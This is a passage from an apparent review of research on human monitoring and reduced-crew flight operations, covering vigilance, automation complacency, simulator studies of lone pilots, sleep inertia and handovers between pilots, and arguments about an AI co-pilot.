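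It's unclear how far the decrement applies outside the laboratory. Mackworth's double steps lasted only a moment, and many later experiments also used brief signals. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view, and a wrong altitude stays in view until someone corrects it. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) compared the classic experiments with studies of drivers' vigilance and found little overlap between the tasks. Even in the laboratory, the decline doesn't always occur. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* (2023) reports that accuracy fell from 59% to 50% when the task was demanding but stayed at about 65% when it was easier.

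On the other hand, researchers have found a decline during tasks that resemble real jobs, such as detecting network intrusions and supervising partly automated trains. Pilots flying alone in EASA's simulator also reported boredom and fatigue. The evidence for a decline is strongest when people watch for brief, hard-to-detect signals for a long time without a break. It is much weaker for the claim that anyone who monitors anything will be ineffective after half an hour.

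### Trust in a machine that usually works

Automation complacency means checking a system less than its failures warrant because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced it in a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored other systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and rose and fell for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures.

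When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very well whether or not the software's reliability varied. So the complacency arose when the software behaved consistently and other work also needed attention. Giving that other work priority can be sensible, and whether it is fair to call this "complacency" depends on how often the software fails and how serious a missed failure would be.

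Both conditions apply to a lone pilot, who also has to navigate and use the radio, and to an overseer who approves an AI agent's actions between other tasks. The software in the experiment failed several times in a session, but an autopilot may go years without a serious failure. People would presumably check such an autopilot even less, though the experiment can't show how much less.

### Interruptions and wandering thoughts

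In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were dealing with a faulty indicator light and did not notice that their aircraft was descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by giving one pilot the explicit job of monitoring. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) tested how well experienced pilots do this job. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours, took the monitoring role in a full-motion simulator. They had to make the standard call-out as the aircraft descended to each assigned altitude.

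The pilots missed 35 of 142 call-outs, or 25%, and only one pilot made every call. An experimenter sat behind them, so they had good reason to try. Misses did not become more common as a flight segment went on. The segments averaged only 16.5 minutes, but most of the decline in performance in laboratory studies appears within the first 15 minutes.

Pilots who were free when a call-out was due made it 82% of the time, while those who were talking or operating equipment made it 42% of the time. Pilots did not seem to schedule other tasks around the call-outs, perhaps because many of those tasks came from controllers or the other pilot and could not wait.

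About every two minutes, the experimenter asked what the pilot was thinking about. In 36% of cases, the pilot's thoughts had nothing to do with the flight. The figure was 43% when pilots had no other task and 10% when they were busy. *Thoughts in flight* (2014), an earlier paper by Casner and Schooler, cites experiments in which pilots using automation could not answer basic questions about their situation. These results cast doubt on flight instructors' hope that pilots will use the time that automation frees to plan ahead.

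Pilots had some control over when their minds wandered. During the approach, they had to wait between assigned altitudes, and 84% of their unrelated thoughts came during these waits and did no visible harm. During the arrival, each altitude followed directly on the last, so there were few waits. In that phase, pilots who were thinking about the flight when the experimenter next asked had made 91% of their call-outs, compared with 68% for those who were thinking about something else.

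Each pilot also flew some segments as pilot flying. With the highest level of automation on, they reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time in that role and 41% as pilot monitoring, although they mostly watched the automation in both roles. Casner and Schooler suggest that the monitoring role makes a pilot feel less involved in the flight. If so, a lone pilot might have fewer unrelated thoughts than a pilot monitoring does today, while someone who only watches an AI agent work might have as many or more.

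The study was small, and about a third of the missed call-outs fit none of these explanations. The other pilot worked for the experimenters and offered no help, so the pilots being tested had less support than they would in a real crew.

### Looking at a display without noticing the problem

Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded where 20 airline pilots looked during a simulated one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Ten were captains and ten were first officers, and all flew the 747-400 for a living, according to *What's it doing now?*, a presentation on the study (Mumaw, 2000). The researchers were interested in the autopilot's modes, which determine what the aircraft will do next. Short labels on the main display show which mode is active.

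In one test, the autopilot was in a mode that would keep the aircraft level when it was due to descend. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that only four of the 20 pilots made sure the right mode was active in time. Nine others looked at the wrong label and did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why.

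The experimenters also changed a label to a false one three times during each flight and left it there for several minutes. According to a NASA review of pilot monitoring, pilots looked at the false label in 31 cases but said it was wrong in only one. After 34% of the genuine mode changes they made themselves, and 40% of the automatic changes they were less likely to expect, pilots did not look at the label within 20 seconds.

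Inattention is only part of the explanation. Some pilots may have looked at a label without taking it in, as people can when they expect something else. Others may have read it correctly without knowing what it meant for the aircraft. The tested pilots were also flying, while the second pilot assisted the experimenters, so the study does not measure what a separate pilot assigned to monitor would have caught. The finding is still a problem for any cockpit system that tracks a pilot's eyes to confirm that someone is monitoring, because such a system would have counted all 31 looks as successful monitoring.

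A second pilot helps less if both pilots look at the same thing. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews. After taking manual control, the pilot flying spent more than half the time looking at the pitch and bank display. The pilot monitoring also looked at that display more, even though the pilot flying was now paying less attention to the navigation display. Before a 2013 crash at San Francisco, none of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed that the aircraft had become dangerously slow.

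### What airline crews catch on real flights

Simulator studies concentrate difficult events into a short time, so they provide little evidence of how often crews miss things in ordinary service. For Dismukes and Berman's *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 real flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the written procedures that he could see, including trivial ones.

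He recorded 899 deviations from procedure, or 15 per flight. Of these, 391 concerned monitoring, 314 concerned flying and managing the aircraft, and 194 concerned checklists. Late or missing call-outs made up more than half of the monitoring deviations, and the call most often late or missing was the one due 1,000 feet before the assigned altitude. Crews had so many opportunities to deviate that Dismukes and Berman estimated the rate was probably well under 1% per opportunity.

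Crews caught or discussed only 18% of the deviations, which worried the researchers. Airline audits had found a rate of 36% for errors, and one simulator study had found 63%. Berman's figure is lower partly because he recorded minor lapses that other observers would probably have ignored. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of deviations did no more than slightly weaken a safeguard, but 9% left the aircraft in an undesired state, such as flying at the wrong speed.

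Crews caught 14 of 18 wrong actions on the panel where pilots set the autopilot's altitude, speed and heading, but only one of 113 omitted verifications. This suggests that crews catch most errors such as entering the wrong altitude, though 18 cases are very few. Omitted verifications are harder to notice because, unlike a wrong setting, they usually leave nothing to see.

Captains who were monitoring also caught more of the other pilot's deviations (28%) than first officers did (12%). First officers may have noticed more than they mentioned, since often correcting a captain over small things can make a cockpit tense. The catch rate therefore measures people's willingness to speak up as well as their attention.

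### How to recognise these problems in another job

Each of these effects depends on particular features of the work. The table lists the features that make it stronger or weaker.

| Effect | Stronger when | Weaker when |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to report rare faults | Evidence is ambiguous and false alarms are a nuisance | The fault is unmistakable, or a miss is clearly far worse than a false alarm |
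| Vigilance decrement | Signals are brief and faint, and the watch is unbroken | The fault stays visible, or the watcher gets breaks and feedback |
| Automation complacency | The machine is consistently reliable and other tasks compete for attention | Monitoring is the only task, or the machine's reliability visibly varies |
| Mind-wandering | The watcher has nothing to do and feels little involvement | The watcher is busy or in charge of the task |
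| Missed checks after interruptions | Other people decide when the interruptions come | The watcher can postpone other work |

Some of these features conflict. Removing other tasks reduces complacency but leaves more time for thoughts to wander, and adding tasks does the opposite. In Casner and Schooler's study, pilots who were not interrupted made more than four in five of their call-outs, so the conclusion that monitoring offers "few paths to success" is too strong. It is still a fair warning against expecting a single remedy to fix everything.

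### Which remedies work

Breaks and feedback have the clearest measured effects on vigilance, mostly in laboratories. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in vigilance over time. A break makes a system safer only if someone else keeps watch or the machine can safely wait. A pilot alone during an eMCO cruise has neither option, but an overseer might be able to pause an AI agent.

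Recent evidence also supports giving people feedback. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants did an 18-minute task, some with regular reports on their performance. Sensitivity fell by a standardised 1.09 without the reports and by 0.40 with them. But feedback requires someone to know the right answer, and in real monitoring nobody knows about the faults that everyone missed.

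Planting test failures is one way around this problem. Airport security software, for example, adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. Planted failures make targets more common and allow feedback, each of which has improved detection in experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues' results also suggest that people check a machine more when they have reason to doubt it. But this evidence is indirect, and making targets more common also increased false alarms in the disk experiment. A false reading on a real flight could cause an accident, so airlines can only plant failures in simulators, where pilots already expect trouble.

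Crews make required call-outs inconsistently. Pilots in the simulator missed a quarter of their altitude calls, and crews on ordinary flights often left them out or made them late. The NASA review describes a study by Björklund and colleagues in which six crews flew 12 simulated flights with 521 mode changes. The crews called out 146 of the changes, and in 114 cases the pilot spoke before looking at the label that would have confirmed the change. Hearing a call-out is therefore weak evidence that somebody made the check. These results don't show that crews would do as well without call-outs, because no study here compared the two.

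Scheduled active tasks should help in principle, since pilots' thoughts wandered much less when they were busy. But busy pilots also missed more than half of their call-outs. A useful task would therefore have to be part of the monitoring, such as comparing the remaining fuel with the plan, and leave the pilot free when other checks are due. Robert Sumwalt, who has written on cockpit monitoring, suggested that pilots actively monitor more of the flight's figures. Casner and Schooler were doubtful, because the pilots they studied were already formally required to monitor altitude and their minds still wandered.

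Telling people to concentrate harder probably doesn't help. It did nothing for Mackworth's volunteers, and the NASA reviewers didn't expect it to help pilots either. They thought it more promising to train pilots in how the automation behaves and how to keep attention free for busy phases of flight. They favoured repeated cycles of theory, briefing, simulator practice and debriefing, but presented this as a likely but unproven approach.

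Training pilots to move their eyes in a fixed pattern looks less useful. Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues found in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* that successful pilots changed where they looked to suit the problem. Captains caught more than twice as many deviations as first officers, so training junior pilots to speak up might help more, though Dismukes and Berman proposed this without testing it.

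Better displays could help with the mode labels that pilots saw but did not understand. Cranfield University's *How eye tracking technology could improve safety on the flight deck* describes a design that puts green rectangles around the values the automation is controlling, such as speed or altitude, so pilots don't have to work this out from an abbreviation. The idea fits the evidence, but a convincing test would have to show that airline crews catch more wrong modes, not only that they look at the display more.

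*In Search of Vigilance* takes the argument for redesign further. It treats the vigilance decrement as a product of badly designed work that employers impose on people, and holds designers responsible for it. The argument is persuasive where a sensor can detect the fault and sound an alarm, because then nobody has to watch a gauge. It is less persuasive for faults that the designers did not foresee, such as an autopilot correctly following a wrong instruction.

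## What happens when one pilot works alone and then needs help

When something fails in a two-pilot cockpit, one pilot keeps flying while the other works through the checklist. During an eMCO rest period, the pilot at the controls must do both jobs at first. That pilot has to work out what has failed, decide whether to wake the other pilot, wait, and explain the situation before they can share the work. Researchers have tested airline pilots on parts of this sequence in flight simulators, mostly with small numbers of crews.

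### Working out what has failed

The largest comparison of crew sizes is a joint study by NASA and the FAA. Eighteen crews (36 pilots) from five airlines spent two days in a Boeing 737-800 simulator, flying each time from Denver toward Albuquerque. They faced six failures: unreliable airspeed readings, a fuel leak, a runaway rudder trim, a hydraulic leak, a broken generator drive shaft and the loss of both generators.

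For each failure, the researchers compared six runs in each of three conditions. Full crews worked as usual, and lone pilots flew through landing. In the reduced-crew condition, the first officer flew while the captain rested in his seat, wearing a device that blocked the sights and sounds of the flight. The captain rejoined after a fixed two-minute delay. Different pilots flew each version of a failure, so individual skill may explain part of any difference. The cockpit had no new equipment to make up for the missing pilot.

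The hydraulic leak disconnected the autopilot, though a second one still worked. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues report in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* that full crews started the right checklist after an average of 0.9 minutes, compared with 2.9 and 3.4 minutes in the other two conditions. A lone pilot had to steer by hand while looking for the right page of the handbook.

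Two of the six lone pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One captain selected the wrong autopilot mode and lost almost 2,000 feet before he noticed. A first officer worked on checklists for almost ten minutes while the aircraft descended 12,000 feet with no autopilot engaged. He had permission to descend but had not started the descent himself. He switched on the second autopilot only when he read in the checklist that it was available. Neither incident did any harm, but in a full crew one pilot would have had the job of watching the altitude.

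A broken drive shaft is harder to diagnose. Warnings appear for many systems at once, and the aircraft then switches off others to save power, in an order that pilots cannot predict. The most important checklist tells the crew to disconnect the broken drive, which could otherwise damage the generator and start a fire. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues recorded which checklists each crew used. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues did the same for the loss of both generators and looked at where crews chose to land. The table gives the number of runs, out of six in each condition.

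| Outcome | Full crew | Captain resting at first | Lone pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive shaft: chose the right checklist first | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive shaft: used the right checklist before landing | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Drive shaft: lost cabin pressure | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Both generators: asked about better weather elsewhere | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Both generators: landed somewhere other than Denver | 3 | 2 | 0 |

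Half the full crews began with the wrong checklist, so having a second pilot did not guarantee a correct diagnosis. The differences in the first three rows are one or two runs each, so chance could easily explain them.

When choosing where to land, the lone pilots decided faster than the full crews but considered fewer options. With both generators gone, the battery would power the main instruments for at least 30 minutes. Denver was the obvious airport, but it had thunderstorms and low cloud. Grand Junction, the best choice, had no cloud below 10,000 feet. All six lone pilots headed for Denver almost at once without looking for better weather, while three of the full crews landed at Grand Junction. In two early runs, the controller was supposed to mention Grand Junction but didn't, so more full crews might otherwise have gone there.

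Lone pilots also tended to report a higher workload. After the drive-shaft failure, they rated it 67 out of 100 on average, compared with 42 and 47 for the pilots flying in the other two conditions. With six pilots in each group, this difference was not statistically significant. *Cutting Back?* (2018), Werfelman's article for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes NASA's overview of all six failures, in which lone pilots' workload was significantly higher. The test on the drive-shaft failure alone was therefore probably too small to detect the difference.

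In *From Crewed to Single-Pilot Operations*, Faulhaber (2019) had the same 14 pilots fly both alone and with a colleague to account for individual differences. They flew approaches of about two and a half minutes in an Airbus A320 simulator. In calm conditions, their workload was about 38 out of 100 either way. When an engine caught fire, workload averaged 57 alone and 50 with a colleague. The overall effect of crew size on workload was not statistically significant, but pilots reported significantly more time pressure and frustration when flying alone.

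One pilot mistook the landing-gear warning for the fire alarm and crashed on landing with the wheels up. Four pilots carried out the engine-fire procedure when they had a colleague but skipped or abandoned it when alone, and one commented that it would be risky with nobody watching. Another six skipped it in both conditions to concentrate on landing, so skipping it may be sensible that close to the runway. But being alone changed what the first four were prepared to do, which a workload score does not measure.

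Flying alone seems much less of a problem while nothing goes wrong. In *From Flying to Monitoring in the Future Flight Deck*, Gao, Xian and colleagues (2024) asked 57 Boeing 737 pilots to monitor low-visibility approaches, once with a colleague flying and once with only the autopilot. The pilots rated their workload at 2.93 out of 5 with a colleague and 2.87 with only the autopilot. They always flew the lone approach last, after two similar ones, so practice may have made it feel easier.

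Better equipment also helps. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes EASA's study with an Airbus A350, which has more capable automation than the 737. Nine lone pilots faced a hydraulic failure, and all nine carried out the checklist correctly. The aircraft had identified the failure and displayed the steps on a screen, so nobody had to search a handbook. Several pilots said the same failure would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus. But one lone pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the failure, and noticed only because this set off another warning.

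### Deciding whether to call for help

The A350 study, done in Munich in September 2024, was mainly about what happens when a rest period ends early. In each of the nine crews, the captain spent the rest period waiting in a briefing room or at the coffee bar while the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. Every crew flew two scenarios, one with a sick passenger and one in which two hydraulic systems failed one after the other.

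For the hydraulic failure, the crews had a written rule to end the rest period at the first amber warning with a chime. All nine lone pilots called the captain within a few minutes.

The pilots had no such rule for the medical case. After about ten minutes, the cabin crew reported that a passenger felt dizzy. At 20 minutes he was unconscious, and at 30 he was awake and stable. At 35 minutes a doctor on board said his condition was critical and recommended landing as soon as possible. Two pilots called the captain after the first message and two after the second. The other five waited until the fourth, when they could no longer avoid diverting. Under the trial's rules, a returning captain could not help until 15 minutes after the call, so those five would officially fly alone for the first 15 minutes of the emergency.

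The early callers expected more work and wanted time to discuss it. Some late callers thought experienced pilots wait longer, because they have seen medical problems pass and want to reach the destination. The pilots' flying hours support this only weakly. The early callers averaged 7,800 hours and the late callers 9,800, but one early caller had 11,000 and two late callers had 6,000.

Waking the captain also interrupts his rest. If the flight depends on that rest to stay within the limits on working hours, it may not be able to reach its destination. First officers worried about waking a captain for nothing. A simulator can't reproduce these pressures, and some pilots admitted that on a real flight they would probably have waited longer.

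Pilots can hesitate to call for help even when they outrank the person they would call. In EASA's other simulator study, the captain flew while the first officer slept. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) reports that captains hesitated to wake the first officer when their destination airport closed, even though they soon realised that a closure was one of the agreed reasons for ending the rest period.

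One possible rule is to call for help when workload gets too high, but workload varied widely between pilots. In the hydraulic case, two pilots rated mental demand at 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 and two rated it at 0, for the same failure in the same aircraft. The lone pilots' median rating was 7.9 in the hydraulic case and 3.0 in the medical case. Niedermeier and Buch give 4.0 for the medical case in their summary, but their detailed results show that this figure is for the period after the captain had resumed his duties.

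Calling for help early did not always keep the workload down. The highest workload rating for the medical case, 8.5, came from a pilot who called well before the emergency. His crew chose an airport so close that they had to descend steeply and prepare for landing in a hurry.

Deciding whether to call for help adds to the pilot's work. One pilot said that choosing between waking the captain and carrying on with a very sick passenger had taken "quite a lot of mental capacity". He was also following the passenger's condition and the weather at the time.

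### Waiting for the other pilot

After the call, the lone pilot has to decide how much to do before help arrives. In the 737 study, most first officers waited. After the hydraulic leak, only one of six started the right checklist before the captain returned. After the drive-shaft failure, pilots who knew nobody was coming began their first checklist after about 100 seconds, about as soon as full crews did. First officers expecting a captain took 241 seconds on average. So expecting help may delay the work as much as being alone does. A two-minute wait may well be justified to have a second person check each step, but an eMCO pilot would wait longer than that.

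The main reason is sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking just after waking. In the A350 study, the captain was back in his seat one to four minutes after the call, but because of sleep inertia he was not allowed to operate anything or take part in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. Captains broke this rule in six of the nine hydraulic runs and five of the nine medical runs by calculating landing distances, entering data or joining in the choice of airport.

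These captains had not slept, so sitting still understandably felt artificial to them. Several pilots wanted the returning pilot to decide when he was ready, which is convenient but relies on the judgement of someone who may still be groggy. Because help came early, the lone pilots had less to do than they would have had under the procedure, so their workload ratings may be too low.

The hardest decision while waiting for the captain is where to land. A first officer who chooses alone makes a decision that captains regard as theirs, but waiting can make matters worse. One pilot with a failed hydraulic system kept flying towards Iceland until his captain could take part, which took him further from the British airports. By then the aircraft was displaying an instruction to land as soon as possible. "Waiting for 15 minutes is a long time," said one senior first officer, who wanted permission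 to start making the decision himself.

Niedermeier and Buch give two different counts of these solo decisions. Their results chapter lists six in the 18 runs, two of which crews later changed. Their summary gives eight, with four changed. The tables for individual crews match the larger figures only if we count choices that the lone pilot made or prepared after the captain had sat down but was still supposed to be recovering. Once both pilots had considered the choices, crews changed a third or half of them, depending on the count. Not every change corrected a mistake, since one crew just preferred a longer runway and better weather. No full crews flew these scenarios for comparison, so it's unclear how often two pilots would have revised their own first choice.

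### The sleeper and the pilot who stayed awake

The A350 captains had spent the rest period awake, so that study could not measure sleep inertia. Fischer and colleagues measured it with five crews in an A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at 3:00 a.m. after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep. At 6:30 a.m., the first officer put on a sleeping mask in the cockpit seat and the captain flew alone.

Two crews had the full 150-minute rest period, and an engine caught fire 40 minutes after it ended, when any grogginess should have worn off. For the other three crews, the destination airport closed 67 minutes into the rest period, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and the engine caught fire three minutes later. By then, the first officers with usable recordings had been awake for about four minutes, after sleeping for 38 minutes on average.

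Crews with a newly woken first officer pushed the fire button after 1.0 minutes on average, compared with 0.9 minutes for other crews. They released the second fire extinguisher after 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8. They also took longer to clear the fire warning (6.1 minutes against 2.3), mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but that step is not urgent. One of the three woken first officers did not consider himself fit to act. His captain did both pilots' tasks and checked his own actions as well as he could.

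The captains, who were supposed to be the alert ones, struggled too, with four of the five reporting high fatigue during the rest period. Both captains who flew alone for the full 150 minutes were very bored, which fits the research on long watches. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep at the controls. One pointed out that in an emergency, the pilot who had been flying alone might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up. The researchers had not allowed coffee, food or sugary drinks, which probably made the fatigue worse. They also had no crews flying normally for comparison, so some of the fatigue may have come from the early start.

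The times for the fire button were similar, but five crews are too few to show that sleep inertia did no harm. Fischer and colleagues ran no significance tests because they had so few crews. On standard assumptions, the averages and spreads they report give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of sleep inertia that runs from about one minute faster to more than one minute slower. The action took about a minute, so the results are consistent with sleep inertia doubling the time, and also with no effect.

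Rare errors are even harder to detect. If a quarter of newly woken pilots made a serious mistake in this situation, three crews would still have a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of making no such mistake.

Speed may also be the wrong thing to measure, since Fischer and colleagues note that sleep inertia usually affects accuracy more. They did not analyse the harder task, choosing an airport, because that would have needed many more crews. The conditions were also fairly easy for the woken pilots. The two with sleep recordings both woke from light sleep in the morning, and an engine fire tends to make people alert. A pilot woken from deep sleep in the middle of the night to deal with a slow fuel leak might do much worse.

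### Telling the returning pilot what happened

A pilot who returns to help has missed the start of the problem. During the hydraulic leak in the 737 study, one captain came back to find the warnings already reset and the checklist open on the first officer's lap. The first officer did not say which steps he had completed. The captain agreed with the diagnosis, took the open checklist as a sign that the first officer had finished the earlier steps, and went straight to the part about systems that no longer worked. As a result, the captain missed two steps, one of which was to switch off the hydraulic pumps. Kramer and colleagues point out that the electric pump would have kept overheating until it burned out or caught fire.

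A good briefing can also reveal the lone pilot's own mistakes. In the A350 medical case, one pilot decided to divert to Lisbon but overlooked that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. He realised this only while explaining the situation to the captain in the joint briefing, and the crew went to Faro instead. The detour added only a few minutes. If he had noticed on the approach, the crew would have had much less time to find another airport.

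Explaining a plan aloud probably helps the speaker as well as the listener. Some lone pilots in the A350 read their checklists aloud, and nine of the 14 in Faulhaber's study talked themselves through the landing. But talking to oneself doesn't bring in new information, and a returning captain may have missed the same notice as the lone pilot. In another A350 crew, the captain returned early in the medical case and at first chose Lisbon himself. He had not noticed the warning about the airport, possibly because it arrived while he was away.

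Crews seem to brief less formally when they are busy. Niedermeier and Buch list a completed end-of-rest briefing for six of the nine medical runs but only three of the nine hydraulic runs. Most crews in the hydraulic runs still talked through the failure using the aircraft's displays. Some returning captains read the displays themselves instead of waiting for an explanation. This avoids interrupting the pilot flying, but the captain learns only what the aircraft has recorded, not what his colleague has considered or ruled out.

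One result seems to contradict the idea that returning pilots know less. Both pilots rated their situation awareness on a scale that runs from 4 to 70. For the period up to the end of the captain's recovery time, the returning captains had higher median scores than the pilots who had been there throughout:

| Scenario | Lone pilot | Returning captain |
|---|---|---|
| Medical case | 39.0 | 49.6 |
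| Hydraulic failure | 32.8 | 46.9 |

Most captains found it easy to catch up in the hydraulic case. They could call up the list of failures and a page showing the aircraft's state, and one said he understood the situation right away. This suggests that a few minutes with good displays may be enough for a returning pilot to catch up on a failure that the aircraft's systems can identify and display.

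However, the score adds how well a pilot understands the situation to how much attention the pilot has available, then subtracts how demanding the situation seems. A captain who finds the situation ten points less demanding therefore scores ten points higher with the same understanding. The captains were supposed to only watch while their colleagues dealt with the emergency. Once they resumed their duties in the hydraulic case, their median fell to 38.6, almost the same as the other pilots' 37.4. We would expect this if the earlier gap came largely from the captains having less to do.

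People also cannot account for facts they have never heard of when they rate their own awareness. The captains had been away for well under an hour and had not slept, and the ratings from one of the nine were unusable. A test of what each pilot actually knew, such as which airports were open and which systems had failed, would be more convincing. A NASA study, *Pilot Situation Awareness and Its Implications for Single Pilot Operations*, examined a similar question about help from the ground, which is whether ground operators need a preview of a flight before its pilot calls on them.

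### Flying as a crew again

Once the captain had rejoined and caught up, crews in the 737 study mostly worked together as well as full crews did. But when both generators failed, Etherington and colleagues found that crews whose captain had been resting took longer to decide on an airport and flew less accurate approaches than full crews. By the time of the approach, the two pilots had been working together for more than 20 minutes, so they should have flown it just as well. The researchers could not explain the difference, and with six crews it may be due to chance. One crew whose captain had been resting took 48 minutes to land, although the battery might have lasted only 30.

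A full crew can also overlook something. After the double hydraulic failure, three of the nine A350 crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, which still worked. The result ruled out every nearby airport, so even with the second pilot back, they set off in a damaged aircraft for London, about an hour further away. Niedermeier and Buch could not find out whether these crews wanted a larger safety margin or forgot to select reverse thrust in the calculation.

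Werfelman reports NASA's finding that every crew and lone pilot in the 737 study landed safely, which supporters of smaller crews can fairly cite as evidence of how well pilots adapt. But some of the landings counted as safe were very rough. After losing both generators, one lone pilot landed without flaps at 200 knots, when the normal speed was about 140, and ran off the side of the runway before steering back. A crew whose captain had been resting landed harder than the aircraft's design limit and also left the runway.

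The successes are limited evidence of safety because only six lone pilots faced each failure. Even if all six landed safely, the true accident rate for that failure could be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. Treating all 36 lone runs as one sample lowers the limit to 8%, but the failures differed and some pilots flew alone more than once. A simulator study of this size can reveal only problems common enough to turn up in a few runs, so it can't show that a smaller crew meets an equivalent level of safety.

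Pilots made errors in all three conditions, but made more when flying alone than when a captain was resting. NASA had not finished analysing the errors when it published these results. Lone pilots also dropped more tasks. One of them ran no checklist after the drive-shaft failure because flying, talking to controllers and dealing with the fault took all his attention. None of the three lone pilots who lost cabin pressure after that failure put on an oxygen mask, but only two of the four crews with a second pilot did.

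The pilots judged flying alone unsafe even when nothing failed. They considered it acceptable for one pilot to rest while the other flew in normal flight, but not during failures. Their jobs are at stake, which may have influenced their opinions, although they were not wholly against rest periods and thought such breaks could reduce fatigue. One said the arrangement would be fine if the resting pilot could be back within 90 seconds, but a pilot who had been asleep could need far longer than that to think clearly.

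### Getting help sooner

A late call makes the other problems worse. The returning pilot has missed more and has less time to catch up, and the pilot who called is busier and may explain less. Calling as soon as something looks odd avoids most of this, but it will sometimes wake a colleague for nothing, and if that happens often, rest periods lose their purpose. The decision to call depends on the judgement of one person, who may be overloaded, tired or reluctant to bother the captain.

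A written rule worked well for the hydraulic failure, which the aircraft detected and announced. In such cases, the aircraft could wake the resting pilot automatically. It could not do so in the medical case, where the information came from a cabin crew member and changed every few minutes.

For cases like that, Niedermeier and Buch suggest that the two pilots agree before the rest period on reasons for ending it and on where to divert. The first officer could then turn towards an airport the captain had already approved, without deciding alone or waiting 15 minutes. Airlines could also plan working hours so that an interrupted rest does not force the flight to land early. That would remove one reason to delay calling the captain, but airlines would lose some of the flexibility that makes eMCO attractive.

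None of this gives the lone pilot anyone to consult in the first few minutes. Several pilots in the A350 study wanted software that would recommend an airport based on the weather, the runways and any failures on board. They also wanted automatic checks before irreversible actions. Such software might well have ruled out Lisbon immediately if it had received the closure notice, which the lone pilot had on paper.

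## Using an AI system as the second crew member

In the A350 study, lone pilots asked for software that would do small parts of a colleague's job. An AI co-pilot would do the whole job: run checklists, check entries, suggest airports, object to bad decisions, and, if the pilot fell ill, notice and land the aircraft. Harris (2023), in *Single-pilot airline operations*, distinguishes two kinds of machine that might do this. Automation follows rules its designers fixed in advance, while an autonomous system chooses its own actions and may learn, so it can respond differently to the same input on another day.

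### The case for replacing the second pilot

Pilots account for almost 7% of an airline's operating costs, and Harris cites estimates that removing one of the two from the cockpit would save 2% to 4%. Another estimate, based on the Boeing 737-300, is a saving of $1.25 million to $4.38 million per aircraft over 25 years, or $50,000 to $175,000 a year. That isn't much for an aircraft that needs eight or more pilots on the payroll, and the saving would disappear if every flight needed its own helper on the ground. The financial case is stronger for planned 19-seat electric aircraft, because few passengers share the cost of the crew.

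Airlines may also run short of pilots. Boeing expected them to need 612,000 new ones between 2021 and 2040, mostly to staff growing fleets.

The safety argument starts from the weaknesses of human co-pilots, such as fatigue, which does not affect software. Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024), in *D-5 Report on pilot incapacitation management*, analysed what 4,161 pilots in the EASA project's survey wrote about incapacitation or impairment they had seen. Fatigue came up most often, in 39% of the answers, and many of those pilots had fallen asleep or watched a colleague do so.

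Human co-pilots also miss a lot. Crews on the ordinary flights that Berman observed caught or discussed only 18% of deviations from procedure. Harris reports that poor crew coordination contributed to 23% of fatal jet accidents, getting too low and slow to 12%, and poor awareness of position to 27%. In many of these accidents, the second pilot must have failed to notice the problem or to communicate it effectively. But accident figures leave out the errors that a second pilot caught in time, and Harris calls the number of those "unknown and unknowable".

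Some accidents happen despite having two pilots on board. In the Helios Airways accident of 2005, lack of oxygen incapacitated both pilots. In the Germanwings crash of 2015, one pilot deliberately crashed the aircraft. Harris argues that a system able to overrule the pilot would add protection in such cases. However, a fault or a hacker could also cause the system to overrule a healthy pilot.

These arguments are good reasons to put better software in the cockpit but weaker reasons to remove a pilot, because an airline could add the software and keep both pilots, giving up only the savings from a smaller crew.

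### Why the aircraft may be the easy part

Harris thinks engineers can probably build a single-pilot airliner, since much of the technology already exists in drones and single-seat military aircraft. Running an airline with such aircraft may be harder. Before a flight, two pilots share up to an hour of work on the route, the weather and the fuel, and one of them inspects the outside of the aircraft. An engineer or dispatcher could take over some of this, but the captain has to sign for the aircraft, and pilots begin to form their understanding of the flight while they prepare for it.

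Training is a more awkward problem, because pilots now learn to be captains by flying as first officers. Harris asks where they would get that experience if every pilot is a captain, unless the airline keeps some two-pilot flights. A better AI co-pilot would not help with this. Passenger acceptance also matters, and in one survey Harris cites, half of passengers were willing to fly with a single pilot.

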